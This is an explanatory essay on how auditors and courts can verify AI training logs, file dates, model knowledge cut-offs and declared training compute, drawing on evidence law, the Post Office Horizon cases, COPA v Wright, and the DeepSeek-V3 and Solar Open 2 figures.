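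Hearsay is a person's out-of-court statement that a party offers to prove what it asserts. Courts generally exclude it because the other side cannot cross-examine that person. The federal rules apply only to statements by people, so the step numbers, times and error figures that the software recorded automatically are generally not hearsay. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, gives a practical reason for saying that AI output is not hearsay either, which is that the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a process.

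An engineer typed the word "random", so it is hearsay if the company offers it to prove how training began, even though it is in the same file as entries the machine generated. It might still be admissible under Rule 803(6), the exception for business records. The company would have to show that someone with knowledge made the entry at about the time of the event, and that it kept such logs as a regular part of its business. The buyer could respond that the source was untrustworthy. Invoices and purchase orders need the same exception, but the sale contract usually does not, because signing it created the obligations in dispute.

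The company must also authenticate the log, which means offering enough evidence for a jury to reasonably find that it is what the company claims. Under Rule 901(b)(9), the company can do this by describing the system that produced the log and showing that the system "produces an accurate result". Since 2017, Rule 902(13) has let a qualified person certify a system's output in writing instead of testifying. Rule 902(14) allows a similar certificate for copied data, usually because the copy and the original have the same hash. A matching hash shows that the copy is exact, so any false entry in the original will also be in the copy.

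A vague certificate may not be enough to authenticate machine records. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, examines 19 federal opinions issued between January 2020 and April 2026. In one, a Mississippi court held that data about a UPS truck's movements was not self-authenticating, because the certificates did not address the accuracy of the system that recorded it. In another, a New York court declined to approve spreadsheets of encrypted messages in advance, because the government's certificate did nothing to establish their origin or reliability. The party offering the evidence relied on Rule 901(b)(9) in only two of the 19 cases, while 13 opinions mention testimony from a witness with knowledge. Written opinions overrepresent disputed evidence, but in these disputes judges still relied largely on witnesses to understand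 the machines.

The essay also discusses law professor Edward Imwinkelried's proposal to repeal Rule 901(b)(9). He argues that the rule confuses whether a record is genuine with whether the process behind it is reliable, and that reliability calls for a stricter test. The judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules agrees that the rule is "an odd fit" but has not moved to delete it. The training log with the false entry supports Imwinkelried's point, since it is genuine but misleading.

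The same committee has spent three years considering AI evidence. In August 2025 it published a draft Rule 707, which would have applied the reliability test for expert testimony to some "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) objected that the phrase, read literally, includes a computer printout. The Department of Justice warned of "profound and non-salutary impacts on litigation", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, suggested covering "computer-generated conclusions" instead of "machine-generated evidence".

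In May 2026 the committee narrowed the draft to AI, defined as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions. Furman explains that the redraft would ordinarily require an expert to show how the system reliably produced the evidence, though a court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The definition would probably cover a program that estimates whether one model derives from another, but not a plain training log, because logging software only records events.

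Rule 707 is still a draft. The committee's parent body sent it back for further study in June 2026, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The *Texas Law Review* essay gives December 2029 as the earliest possible start. That date may be optimistic, since Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

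### The English presumption and the Post Office cases

In criminal cases in England and Wales, courts presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, according to the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). This presumption makes it easier for a party to rely on computer evidence.

The law used to be stricter about computer evidence. According to the Labour peer Baroness Chakrabarti's summary in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required a party to show that nobody had used the computer improperly, that it had worked properly at all material times, and that any faults had not affected the output. Parliament repealed the section in 1999 on the advice of the Law Commission, which thought the presumption that computers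 work properly would be easy to displace. Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable* recounts that the Commission expected courts to demand very little from a defendant who could not reasonably produce more.

This did not protect the sub-postmasters who ran local Post Office branches. Horizon, Fujitsu's accounting system for the branches, reported shortfalls that had never occurred, and the Post Office prosecuted sub-postmasters for theft and false accounting. Courts wrongly convicted hundreds of them, according to the UK government's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*. One of them, Seema Misra, was eight weeks pregnant when she went to prison. The Court of Appeal later quashed her conviction.

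Horizon had bugs, so some of its entries were false when they were recorded. Fujitsu also had an office that altered sub-postmasters' balances, according to a speech by the Conservative peer Lord Arbuthnot in Parallel Parliament. A change in a branch's accounts therefore did not prove that the sub-postmaster had made it. A hash chain would have preserved the false entries without exposing them. If Fujitsu staff had made their changes through the system, the chain would also have recorded those changes as valid new entries. Investigators would therefore still have needed a reliable record of who made each change.

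The presumption's contribution to these convictions is disputed. DIGIT reports the government's view that the cause was a deliberate failure to examine and disclose evidence properly, which a different presumption would not have prevented. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* adds that, to its author's knowledge, nobody cited the presumption in a sub-postmaster's case. But the presumption and the failure to disclose probably reinforced each other. The Post Office did not have to prove that Horizon worked, so it had little reason to bring the fault records to court, and defendants could not point to faults without those records.

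Restoring section 69 might not have solved this, because courts sometimes demanded little proof under it. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills had been working. Neither section 69 nor the presumption guaranteed the sub-postmasters the access they needed to Horizon's fault records.

Reform has been slow. The Ministry of Justice called for evidence in January 2025. In February 2026 Chakrabarti proposed bringing back section 69, and in March a milder test under which a court would have to be "reasonably satisfied" that challenged computer evidence was reliable. She withdrew both amendments. In the March debate, as recorded on Parallel Parliament, Arbuthnot said his impression was that the minister was determined to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules instead. He also cited a letter in which the minister said that France requires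 proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and that Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols. The bill received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, according to Westminster Brief's *Victims and Courts Act 2026* (2026), and the presumption appears to remain in place.

Probable Futures, a university research project, has proposed that the scrutiny given to computer evidence should depend on the kind of system that produced it. Its three tiers are complex probabilistic systems, semi-automated technologies, and regulated devices that follow fixed rules. Training logs do not fit neatly into any tier because the software that writes them follows fixed rules but is unregulated.

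Records can also become hard to check when their owner has no information about the software that produced them. Lord Beamish, a Labour peer, said in Parallel Parliament that the Post Office had no information about Capture, the system that preceded Horizon, when he first exposed its faults, so campaigners had to piece together how it worked. AI developers change their training software often, so a similar problem could easily arise. An auditor who might need a log in five years should ask the company to keep the logging code, the settings and the list of known bugs with it.

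### Signatures, seals and ledgers in the EU

EU law also has presumptions about electronic records, but they cover less than the English one. Under the eIDAS regulation, which governs electronic identification and trust services, a qualified electronic signature has the same legal effect as a handwritten signature. To make one, a person needs a certified device and a certificate from a supervised provider. Organisations can similarly use a qualified electronic seal, and courts presume that the sealed data has not changed and that it comes from the organisation named in the seal. Courts also presume that the date and time on a qualified timestamp are accurate.

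Seals suit logs because a server can apply them automatically. If the cloud provider seals its usage log, anyone who claims that the log was forged or edited has to prove it. Courts would not presume, however, that the provider's software counted the chips correctly. A 2024 amendment added qualified electronic ledgers, whose entries courts presume to be intact and in the right order. A developer that kept its training log in such a ledger would benefit from that presumption, but would still need other evidence that the entries were true.

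### Are logs more trustworthy than papers?

People who prefer logs to signed papers tend to argue that machines have no motive to lie, record events as they happen and leave nothing out, and that a long log is too detailed to fake.

The people who write and configure logging software may have a motive to falsify its records. Dishonest staff arguably have to do more to falsify a log than a letter, and so leave more evidence, such as altered code, a changed setting or an administrator's login. The auditor can find this evidence only by examining the code, settings and access records. If the company provides only the finished log, the log protects the auditor no better than a letter would.

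A log made as events happen avoids the lapses of memory that might affect a letter written in October about a run in March. Horizon also recorded transactions as they happened, but it got some of them wrong. Software faults are easier to test for than bad memories, because an auditor can feed the program known inputs and check the results. The auditor needs access to the program to do this. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, asked in Parallel Parliament how a person could contest a computer error without proper access to the system that made it.

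Even a very detailed log can be faked. Nobody could type 691,200 plausible lines by hand, but a short program could produce them by adjusting the numbers in a real log from a smaller run. Detail is still useful because it gives an auditor more to compare. The step times have to fit the speed of the chips, and the chips' power use has to fit the electricity bill. A forger who doesn't know which comparisons the auditor will make has to get all of them right.

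The weakest part of the case for logs is that they may be incomplete. People decide what a system records and can delete records later. Systems also lose data by accident. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* describes a bug in the English court service's software that lost or overwrote evidence, or made it appear lost. A Merkle tree can reveal that a company removed entries from a log after committing to it, but not that the company kept a second log for 3,000 undisclosed chips.

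A company director can sign a statement that the company has disclosed every cluster it used for a training run. Logs can't provide this assurance, because a system has no record of machines it was never connected to. The director may be lying, but if undisclosed chips used for the run are later found, an identifiable person has made a false statement.

Who controls a record therefore matters more than whether it is a log or a signed paper. The cloud provider's log is better evidence of which machines ran than a signed letter from the hypothetical company. For payments, a signed letter from the bank is better evidence than a log from the company's own accounting software. Usually no outside party is involved with the starting weights, so an auditor should ask for both a log and a signed paper. The company would deposit hashes of the log during the run. Afterwards, a named officer would sign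 a paper that gives the final root hash, describes how the logging worked and states that no other logs exist.

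## Establishing when a record or a model was made

A hash deposited outside the company also helps to date a file, and disputes often depend on the date. A developer accused of copying a model released in May has a reason to say that it finished training its own in April. In the invented example, the buyer and seller backdated their contract to move the sale into an earlier year's accounts.

A digital file doesn't age, and a copy made today can be identical to the original. Checkers therefore look for the earliest and latest dates on which someone could have made the file. Proof that the file existed at a given time sets the latest date, and content that nobody could have known or used before a given time sets the earliest. A company that wants to prove an early date needs evidence that the file existed by then, while an auditor who suspects backdating looks for content that wasn't available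 on the claimed date.

### Timestamps and public logs

The usual proof that a file existed by a given time is a timestamp, a signed statement from an outside party called a timestamping authority. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), also called RFC 3161, sets out the standard procedure.

To timestamp its weights, the invented company hashes the 200-gigabyte file and sends the authority only the hash, usually with a large random number. The authority adds a serial number and the time from a reliable clock. It signs all of this, including the random number, with a private key that it uses for nothing else, and returns the result, called a token. The company checks the signature and the hash, and uses the random number to confirm that the token is not a copy of an old one. Years later, an auditor can hash the weights again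 and compare the result with the hash in the token. If the hashes match and the signature is valid, the weights existed when the authority signed.

The timestamping authority receives only a file's hash, so a company can timestamp model weights and other files without disclosing them. But the authority doesn't know what the hash represents, and the standard forbids it from naming the requester in the token. A thief could therefore timestamp stolen weights and get a token as valid as the developer's. A token also doesn't show what else the company timestamped. A dishonest seller could timestamp two versions of a contract in October, one for $10 million and one for $20 million, and later produce whichever suited it.

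If someone steals the authority's private key, they can issue tokens with any date. Adams and colleagues warn that nobody can then trust any token signed with that key, although an audit trail of the tokens the authority issued may help separate genuine tokens from forged ones. They also suggest getting tokens from two authorities, because a forger would need both keys. Even a safe key has a limited life, so the owner of an old token should have it timestamped again.

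Timestamps can also keep other signatures trustworthy after a signing key is stolen. Suppose the cloud provider discovers in June that a thief has its signing key, and cancels the key. An auditor would normally doubt every bill signed with it. But a bill timestamped in April is still valid, because the provider signed it before cancelling the key and, as far as anyone knows, before the theft.

In the EU, the eIDAS regulation presumes that a timestamp is accurate only if it is "qualified", which means that it comes from a supervised provider, uses a clock tied to Coordinated Universal Time, and makes any later change to the data detectable. If a company has a qualified timestamp for a model's weights, anyone who claims that the weights did not exist on the stamped date would have to prove it. A court can still consider an ordinary timestamp, but the company may have to show that the provider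 was reliable. Both kinds of timestamp record when the provider stamped the file, which may be hours or years after the company made it.

A company can also publish the hash somewhere that many people will keep copies of it. In 1995, Surety, which grew out of Haber and Stornetta's work on hash chains, began printing a hash in the *New York Times* every week. To change one of those hashes, a forger would have to alter newspapers in libraries around the world. Online logs built as Merkle trees offer similar protection, as long as outsiders keep the old roots.

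Releasing a model's weights openly helps establish when it was made, because other people download and keep copies. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) treats the release date of an open-weight model as a firm limit on how recent its training data can be. It treats the date as less reliable for models available only through their vendor's servers, where outsiders cannot inspect the file.

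### Dates from the author's own computer

Most files have no timestamp, but nearly all have metadata, information a computer stores about a file, including the dates it was created and last changed. The computer takes these dates from its own clock. A user can set the clock back, save the file and reset the clock, or change the dates directly with an ordinary command. Metadata can also mislead by accident, since copying a file may give the copy a new creation date.

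The dates in a code repository can be faked. Git, the system most programmers use, stores each change as a "commit" with a date and the hash of the previous commit, so the project's history forms a hash chain. The date comes from the engineer's machine, and the engineer can enter a different one. Someone could write all the training code in September and give its 500 commits dates from January to May. The chain would still be valid, because it protects the order of the commits but doesn't verify their dates. If the team uploaded its work to a hosting service such as GitHub, the service's logs of when the commits arrived are much better evidence. An auditor needs to request those logs, because the project's web page normally displays the dates from the engineer's machine.

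Dates on web pages are also unreliable. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and limited the results to pages dated January to September 2024. One result was dated 14 January but highlighted the prize, which the Nobel committee announced in October. Website owners often update a page without changing its date, so a company's website is poor evidence of when it announced a model.

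### Clues that a file is newer than its date

The page mentions the prize, so someone must have changed the page after the announcement, whatever date it displays. Training records contain similar clues, which a forger can easily miss because software inserts many of them automatically.

| Clue | What it suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A log dated March lists software released in June | Someone wrote or changed the log in June or later | The developer may have had a test version before the release |
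| The log names a chip that was not yet on sale | Someone wrote or changed the log after the chip became available | Large customers often get early samples |
| The file contains a public random number from 9 March | Someone finished the file on or after 9 March | Anyone can copy an old number into a new file |
| The model can describe an unexpected event of 10 June | Someone changed the weights after 10 June | The model may have guessed or used a search tool |

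Clues such as the software version recorded in a file show when the file was last saved, which may be much later than the first draft. Someone who opens a genuine 2024 contract in 2026 and saves it may add a 2026 software version to the file without changing a word of the contract. An auditor who finds such a version number should ask for other copies before calling the contract a forgery.

An honest company can show that a record was made no earlier than a certain date by including a public random number that nobody could have predicted. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's beacon publishes a new one every minute. If the invented company's software writes the current number into the first line of the training log on 9 March, and the company timestamps that line that evening, the earliest and latest times the line could have been written are less than a day apart. Bitcoin's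 pseudonymous creator, Satoshi Nakamoto, did something similar by including a headline from *The Times* of 3 January 2009 in the first block of Bitcoin's ledger.

### What a model can answer about recent events

Model weights often contain unintended evidence of the earliest date the model could have been made. A model trained only on text from before May cannot reliably describe an unexpected event in June. Developers often publish a knowledge cut-off, the date when the training data ends, but in *BlindToChange* (2026) four of the eight providers had not reported one.

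Work on measuring cut-offs from outside goes back to *Dated Data*, by Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024). They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured each model's perplexity on them, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. They called the month with the lowest perplexity the model's effective cut-off for Wikipedia.

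Models trained on the Pile, a public dataset, had an effective cut-off of March 2020, the date of the dataset's Wikipedia copy. The RedPajama models were trained on data that included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but their perplexity was lowest on versions from mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues searched the data and found that more than 80 per cent of its Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023. Web crawls had picked up many old copies, and the duplicate filters had missed them. A model's effective cut-off can therefore be years earlier than its newest training data.

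*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) repeated this method on five more models. But the method requires a model's internal probabilities, which many vendors do not share, so most later researchers have asked models questions instead. Pęzik and colleagues used 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025 and looked for dates after which the answers suddenly got worse. In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) asked 9,000 multiple-choice questions about financial facts from January 2023 to September 2026. They define the measured cut-off as the first month in which accuracy has fallen to its later, lower level.

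| Model | Cut-off stated by the developer | Measured cut-off | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Mid-2024 | September 2023 | Pęzik and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | Partial drop in February 2023, sharp drop in December 2024 | Pęzik and colleagues |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 for reliable knowledge, July 2025 for all training data | February 2025 | Li and colleagues |
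| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 | Li and colleagues |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 | Li and colleagues |

A model's measured knowledge cut-off is often too early to show when training ended. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it matches the date Anthropic gives for reliable knowledge, but the training data extends five months past that date. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) tested 15 models and found measured cut-offs up to eight months before the vendors' dates.

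The two OpenAI models differ in the other direction. Astra's accuracy did not fall to its low level until June, which suggests it had learned some facts published after its stated cut-off of 30 April. The estimate for Sol is less precise because repeating the analysis on resampled questions gave dates from March to June. A developer's statement may also cover only part of the data. According to *Re-Search* (2026), DeepSeek says in its public summary for V4-Flash that it collected some of the data by about May 2025, while Jia's test puts the cut-off at July.

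A model's failure to answer is weak evidence of when it was trained, partly because the result depends heavily on the questions. For Llama 3.3 70B, whose developer states a cut-off of December 2023, Pęzik and colleagues found the last sharp drop in September 2023. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) tested the same model on a different set of facts and found that it did no better than chance on those from after mid-2021. The wording of the questions also affects the result. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tested models on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform and concluded that most models that had learned of the changes would look outdated if asked plain questions, because they give the old answer by default.

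Asking a model for its cut-off date is even less reliable. GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, nearly three years before the date OpenAI gives. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, GPT-5 answered 76 per cent of the test facts correctly but claimed to know only 38 per cent. When it was told to answer as of a past date, the share it claimed to know fell from 39 per cent to 1 per cent, while its accuracy hardly changed. An auditor should therefore make the model answer factual questions and score the answers. This also makes it harder for a developer to disguise new weights as old ones by instructing the model to say it doesn't know.

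### A worked bracket

Suppose a developer says it finished training a model in April and gives an auditor the weights with a timestamp from 1 September. The auditor hashes the file and checks the hash against the timestamp token to confirm that these are the weights the authority stamped.

The auditor then runs the model on a machine with no internet connection and all search tools off. The auditor should test the weights directly, because the developer's chat service may add recent facts through hidden instructions. Paleka and colleagues cite a report that the instructions for Anthropic's Claude.ai mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the model's cut-off was November 2024.

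The auditor asks the model for details of an unexpected event on 10 June, such as the town, the owner's name and the number of people injured in a factory fire. The auditor also asks about similar events from earlier years, to check whether the model can answer such questions at all. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) makes the same check on models meant to contain only historical text, because failing to recall later events means little if a model cannot recall earlier ones. Finally, the auditor asks about events after 1 September. The timestamped weights cannot contain these, so correct answers mean that the questions are too easy to guess or the test machine has a leak.

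If the model reliably describes the fire and passes both controls, someone last changed the weights between 10 June and 1 September, so the claim that training ended in April is false for this file. The result would also contradict the invented company's account, since an 80-day run starting on 9 March ends on 27 May.

The developer might reply that the main training run did end in April, and that it fine-tuned the model on newer text in July. This is plausible, because developers often collect examples of users' preferences after the main run, and Paleka and colleagues note that these examples can leak a little newer information into a model. The auditor can request the April checkpoint and ask it the same questions. If it also describes the fire, the developer's explanation is wrong. If the developer did not keep that checkpoint, the test cannot show when the main run ended.

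The developer might also say that the model guessed. Paleka and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4o with a stated cut-off of October 2023 could correctly date a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to 15 November. This suggested later knowledge, but the researchers could not rule out a guess because newspapers had discussed a November visit in October. Pęzik and colleagues rejected questions about scheduled events for this reason, and warned that a model has a 50 per cent chance of guessing the winner of a tennis match.

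A high score is unlikely to come from guessing if the questions cover many unrelated surprising events. A model that guesses at random on 20 such questions, each with four options, will get five right on average, and its chance of getting 15 or more right is about four in a million.

If the model cannot describe the fire, the auditor learns much less, because training may have ended in April or may have continued until August on text that did not mention the fire.

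### COPA v Wright

The fullest judicial test of backdated digital documents is a case about who created Bitcoin. Craig Wright, an Australian computer scientist, claimed to be Satoshi Nakamoto and produced many documents to support the claim. The Crypto Open Patent Alliance (COPA), an industry group, asked the High Court of England and Wales to declare that he was not. After a six-week trial, the judge announced in March 2024 that Wright was not Satoshi, and he gave his reasons that May in *COPA v Wright Identity Issue Trial* (Mellor, 2024).

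Wortley's *COPA v Wright* (2024), a summary from the law firm that represented COPA, reports the judge's finding of forgery "on a grand scale" and a worldwide injunction against further lawsuits by Wright. The High Court's 150-page *COPA v Wright Identity Issue Judgment Appendix* (2024) sets out the findings on individual forgery allegations.

Most of the forgery allegations rested on the work of COPA's forensic expert, Patrick Madden, but Wright's own experts agreed with much of it. According to *Developments in the expert evidence*, an extract from the judgment, Wright's expert and Madden examined 47 of the documents Wright relied on and jointly concluded that 32 had manipulated metadata or were unreliable for other reasons.

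One document shows how the lower-bound clues worked. HackerNoon's *How Forensic Experts Exposed Dr Wright's Alleged Document Forgery*, which reprints part of the appendix, says that it was created with a 2020 version of Windows. A similar deleted version had a 2019 timestamp from Grammarly, the grammar checker. Both dates are more than ten years after Satoshi published the Bitcoin white paper in 2008.

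Wright accepted that someone had tampered with the document but blamed another man. The software versions helped to show when the file was made, but not who made it. The judge found the agreed expert evidence convincing and concluded that Wright had forged the document himself.

Some documents had overlapping editing times, as if one person had been working on several at once. Madden recognised that this could happen innocently if someone used more than one computer, and did not call any document inauthentic on that basis alone. In one later batch, only a minority of files contained information he could analyse forensically, although several of those showed strong signs of backdating.

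Wright was still producing forged evidence during the trial. He testified that Ontier, his former solicitors, had received login details for some accounting software in late 2019, and that he had emails to prove it. *Court Reveals Wright's 2024 MYOB Email Was Manipulated to Support False Claims*, another extract from the judgment, records that he knew he had recently forged those emails. The judge could compare the forged version with the genuine emails from 2 December 2019. Contracts and invoices that a company has emailed can be checked the same way, because the recipient should have a copy that the company cannot edit.

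## Checking a declared training run against its own figures

An auditor can test a declaration about a training run even when the developer is the only source, because the figures in it have to fit one another. The auditor can calculate the training compute from the declared model size and amount of training text, then again from the declared number of chips and the hours they ran. If the declaration is honest, the two results should be close.

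### Two ways to calculate training compute

The parameter method starts from the model. Developers split training text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. To predict each token, the program multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per weight. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as much arithmetic again, or four operations per weight. This gives six operations per weight for every token:

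training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

(Parameters are the same thing as weights.)

The hardware method starts from the chips:

training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

A chip's peak speed is its manufacturer's figure for the most operations it can perform per second. Utilisation is the share of this speed that the training run achieves. It is always well below 100 per cent, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives a typical range of 20 to 60 per cent for language models.

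The invented company's figures pass this test. Its model has 100 billion weights, so the declared 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP corresponds to about 18 trillion tokens. If its 4,000 chips were Nvidia H100s, each with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second, they could have performed 2.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 80 days at full speed. The declared compute is 40 per cent of that.

Developers often leave out the utilisation, so the most practical check is usually to calculate it from the other figures. A result above 100 per cent is impossible, and one far outside the usual range means that one of the figures is wrong or that they don't all describe the same work.

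The parameter method is an approximation that omits most of the computation for attention, the part of the model that compares each token with earlier ones. That computation grows with the length of the text, but omitting it usually makes little difference. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare the method's 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP with 4.06 × 10<sup>25</sup> from a detailed calculation, a gap of about 6 per cent.

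### How close the two answers should be

Erben and colleagues recommend that the EU require developers to report both estimates. They expect honest estimates to differ by up to about a factor of two, and consider a gap of more than ten times implausible enough to be evidence of non-compliance. A regulator could then demand the inputs to both formulas. Demanding them for gaps of two to ten times would also be sensible, since few honest declarations should fall in that range.

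They suggest using the harmonic mean of the two estimates as the final figure. This kind of average lies closer to the lower estimate, which matters near a legal threshold. If a developer's estimates are 0.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> and 1.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the ordinary average is 1.05 × 10<sup>25</sup>, just above the AI Act's threshold for presumed systemic risk, while the harmonic mean is 0.93 × 10<sup>25</sup>, just below it.

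Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the estimates does not detect fraudulent reporting, because the developer supplies the inputs to both. Suppose that the invented company had secretly used another 3,000 chips for the same run. The run would then have used about 1.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, enough to process 32 trillion tokens. If the company declared all the tokens but only 4,000 chips, the implied utilisation would be 70 per cent, and an auditor would have reason to question it. If it also cut the declared tokens to 18 trillion, the implied utilisation would return to 40 per cent and the declared figures would be consistent. The check therefore catches mistakes and careless lies, but a developer who knows the formulas can easily pass it with false figures.

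### DeepSeek-V3: figures that agree

In December 2024, DeepSeek (2024), a Chinese developer, published unusually complete figures for its V3 model. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it is a mixture of experts, a model whose weights are divided into groups, only some of which are used for each token. The formula uses only the 37 billion parameters that are active for each token. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 2.664 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market.

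The parameter method gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. At the H800's peak of 989 TFLOP/s, the declared hours would allow 9.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, so the implied utilisation is about 35 per cent. Mistakenly using all 671 billion parameters would give a utilisation of more than 600 per cent.

The peak depends on how many bits the chip uses to store each number. The 989 TFLOP/s figure is for 16-bit numbers, but DeepSeek did much of the training with 8-bit numbers, which the H800 can process about twice as fast. Utilisation was about 17 per cent when measured against the 8-bit peak. Neither percentage is exact because the run mixed the two formats. An auditor should note which peak a utilisation figure is based on.

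The duration also fits. DeepSeek reports that this stage took less than two months on a cluster of 2,048 chips, which would need about 54 days to run for 2.664 million chip hours. It also gives a rate of 180,000 chip hours per trillion tokens, which comes to exactly 2.664 million for 14.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek probably calculated one of these figures from the other, so the match is not independent evidence.

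*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by DeepSeek's own engineers, gives a more precise figure of about 250 billion training operations per token, compared with 222 billion from the simple formula. This raises the total to 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and the implied utilisation to 39 per cent. The simple formula can also be too high. For Qwen-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, it gives 432 billion operations per token, while the paper gives 394 billion.

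The same arithmetic exposes copying errors. *DeepResearchEval* (2026), a paper on testing AI research tools, includes a statement that V3 took "2,788M" chip hours. That is a thousand times DeepSeek's total of 2.788 million for all stages of training, and it would take 155 years on 2,048 chips. An automated fact-checker caught the error, but its output also included the false claim that DeepSeek had not reported the cost of training.

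V3's figures are therefore plausible for one training run. They do not rule out other runs, and DeepSeek says they leave out earlier research and experiments. They also do not show who owned the chips, because the compute would be the same whether DeepSeek had bought, leased or borrowed them. DeepSeek writes of "our cluster", but calculated its $5.576 million training cost by assuming a rental price of $2 per chip hour.

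### Solar Open 2: figures that need an explanation

Upstage released Solar Open 2 in July 2026 as the successor to Solar Open 100B, whose origins had been disputed in South Korea. *Solar Open 2*, Upstage's page accompanying the weights, lists 15 billion active parameters, about 12 trillion tokens and 2 million hours on Nvidia B200 chips. The B200's peak 16-bit speed is about 2.25 PFLOP/s.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Solar Open 2 |
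|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 15 billion |
| Tokens | 14.8 trillion | About 12 trillion |
| Compute by the parameter method | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |
| Declared chip hours | 2.664 million | 2 million |
| Peak speed per chip (16-bit) | 989 TFLOP/s | 2,250 TFLOP/s |
| Compute at full speed | 9.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |
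| Implied utilisation | 35% | 7% |

Seven per cent is far below the usual range. At 35 per cent, the run would have taken about 380,000 chip hours, less than a fifth of what Upstage declared.

Before contacting the company, a checker should make sure the inputs are right, starting with the B200's peak speed. Nvidia often advertises a speed that assumes the chip can skip some of the zeros in a calculation, which doubles the figure. The 2.25 PFLOP/s used here is the ordinary speed. Using either the advertised speed or the 8-bit peak would halve the implied utilisation to about 3 per cent, which would be even stranger. Rounding doesn't explain the low utilisation either, because it would still be between 5 and 9 per cent if "2M" hours meant anything from 1.5 to 2.5 million.

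Long texts might explain part of the gap. Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) divides the training into 10 trillion tokens of general text, 1 trillion of higher-quality text and a final 0.9 trillion that taught the model to handle up to about a million tokens at once. Attention takes a great deal of computing at that length, because 12 of the model's 48 layers compare each token with all the earlier ones. If every text in the final stage had been a million tokens long, these comparisons would have added roughly 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, but the implied utilisation would still be only about 10 per cent.

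The most likely explanation is that the hours cover more than training on the 12 trillion tokens. The page with the weights does not specify what they include, and Upstage describes a lot of further training. It trained twelve specialist versions of the model, for tasks such as coding and mathematics, partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores. It then trained one model to imitate all twelve. Generating the attempts for reinforcement learning uses chips much less efficiently than processing existing text, and Upstage set aside some chips for that alone. If the 2 million hours include all this work, 7 per cent is unsurprising.

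Small trial runs are a less convincing explanation for the gap. Upstage trained one trial model with 1 billion active parameters on at least 671 billion tokens, which takes about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, or less than 0.5% of the main run's compute. Upstage would have needed a great many such trials to account for it. The total might also include hours when chips were reserved but idle, or runs that crashed and were restarted.

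The figures could also mean that Upstage did more training than it declared. At 35 per cent utilisation, 2 million hours would be enough to train this model on 63 trillion tokens, or to train another model as well. But a company hiding a larger run would have a reason to declare fewer hours, and Upstage volunteered a number that anyone could check.

The gap is also below the Joint Research Centre study's tenfold threshold for implausibility. At the usual 20 to 60 per cent utilisation, the hardware method gives three to nine times as much compute as the parameter method, where a twofold difference is expected. This justifies asking Upstage how many of the hours went into each stage of training, but not accusing it of a false declaration.

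Other organisations may have records that could help confirm the answer. Upstage says that Lablup, a member of its consortium, built and operated the chip clusters, and that a government agency supported the project under a programme's "GPU Track". Lablup's usage logs would be especially useful, although Lablup is not fully independent because it is a project partner.

### What to count as training compute

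DeepSeek's report gives the kind of breakdown that would settle the question about Solar Open 2: 2.664 million GPU hours for the main run, 119,000 for extending the model to longer texts and 5,000 for the final training. But people disagree about whether such a breakdown includes enough.

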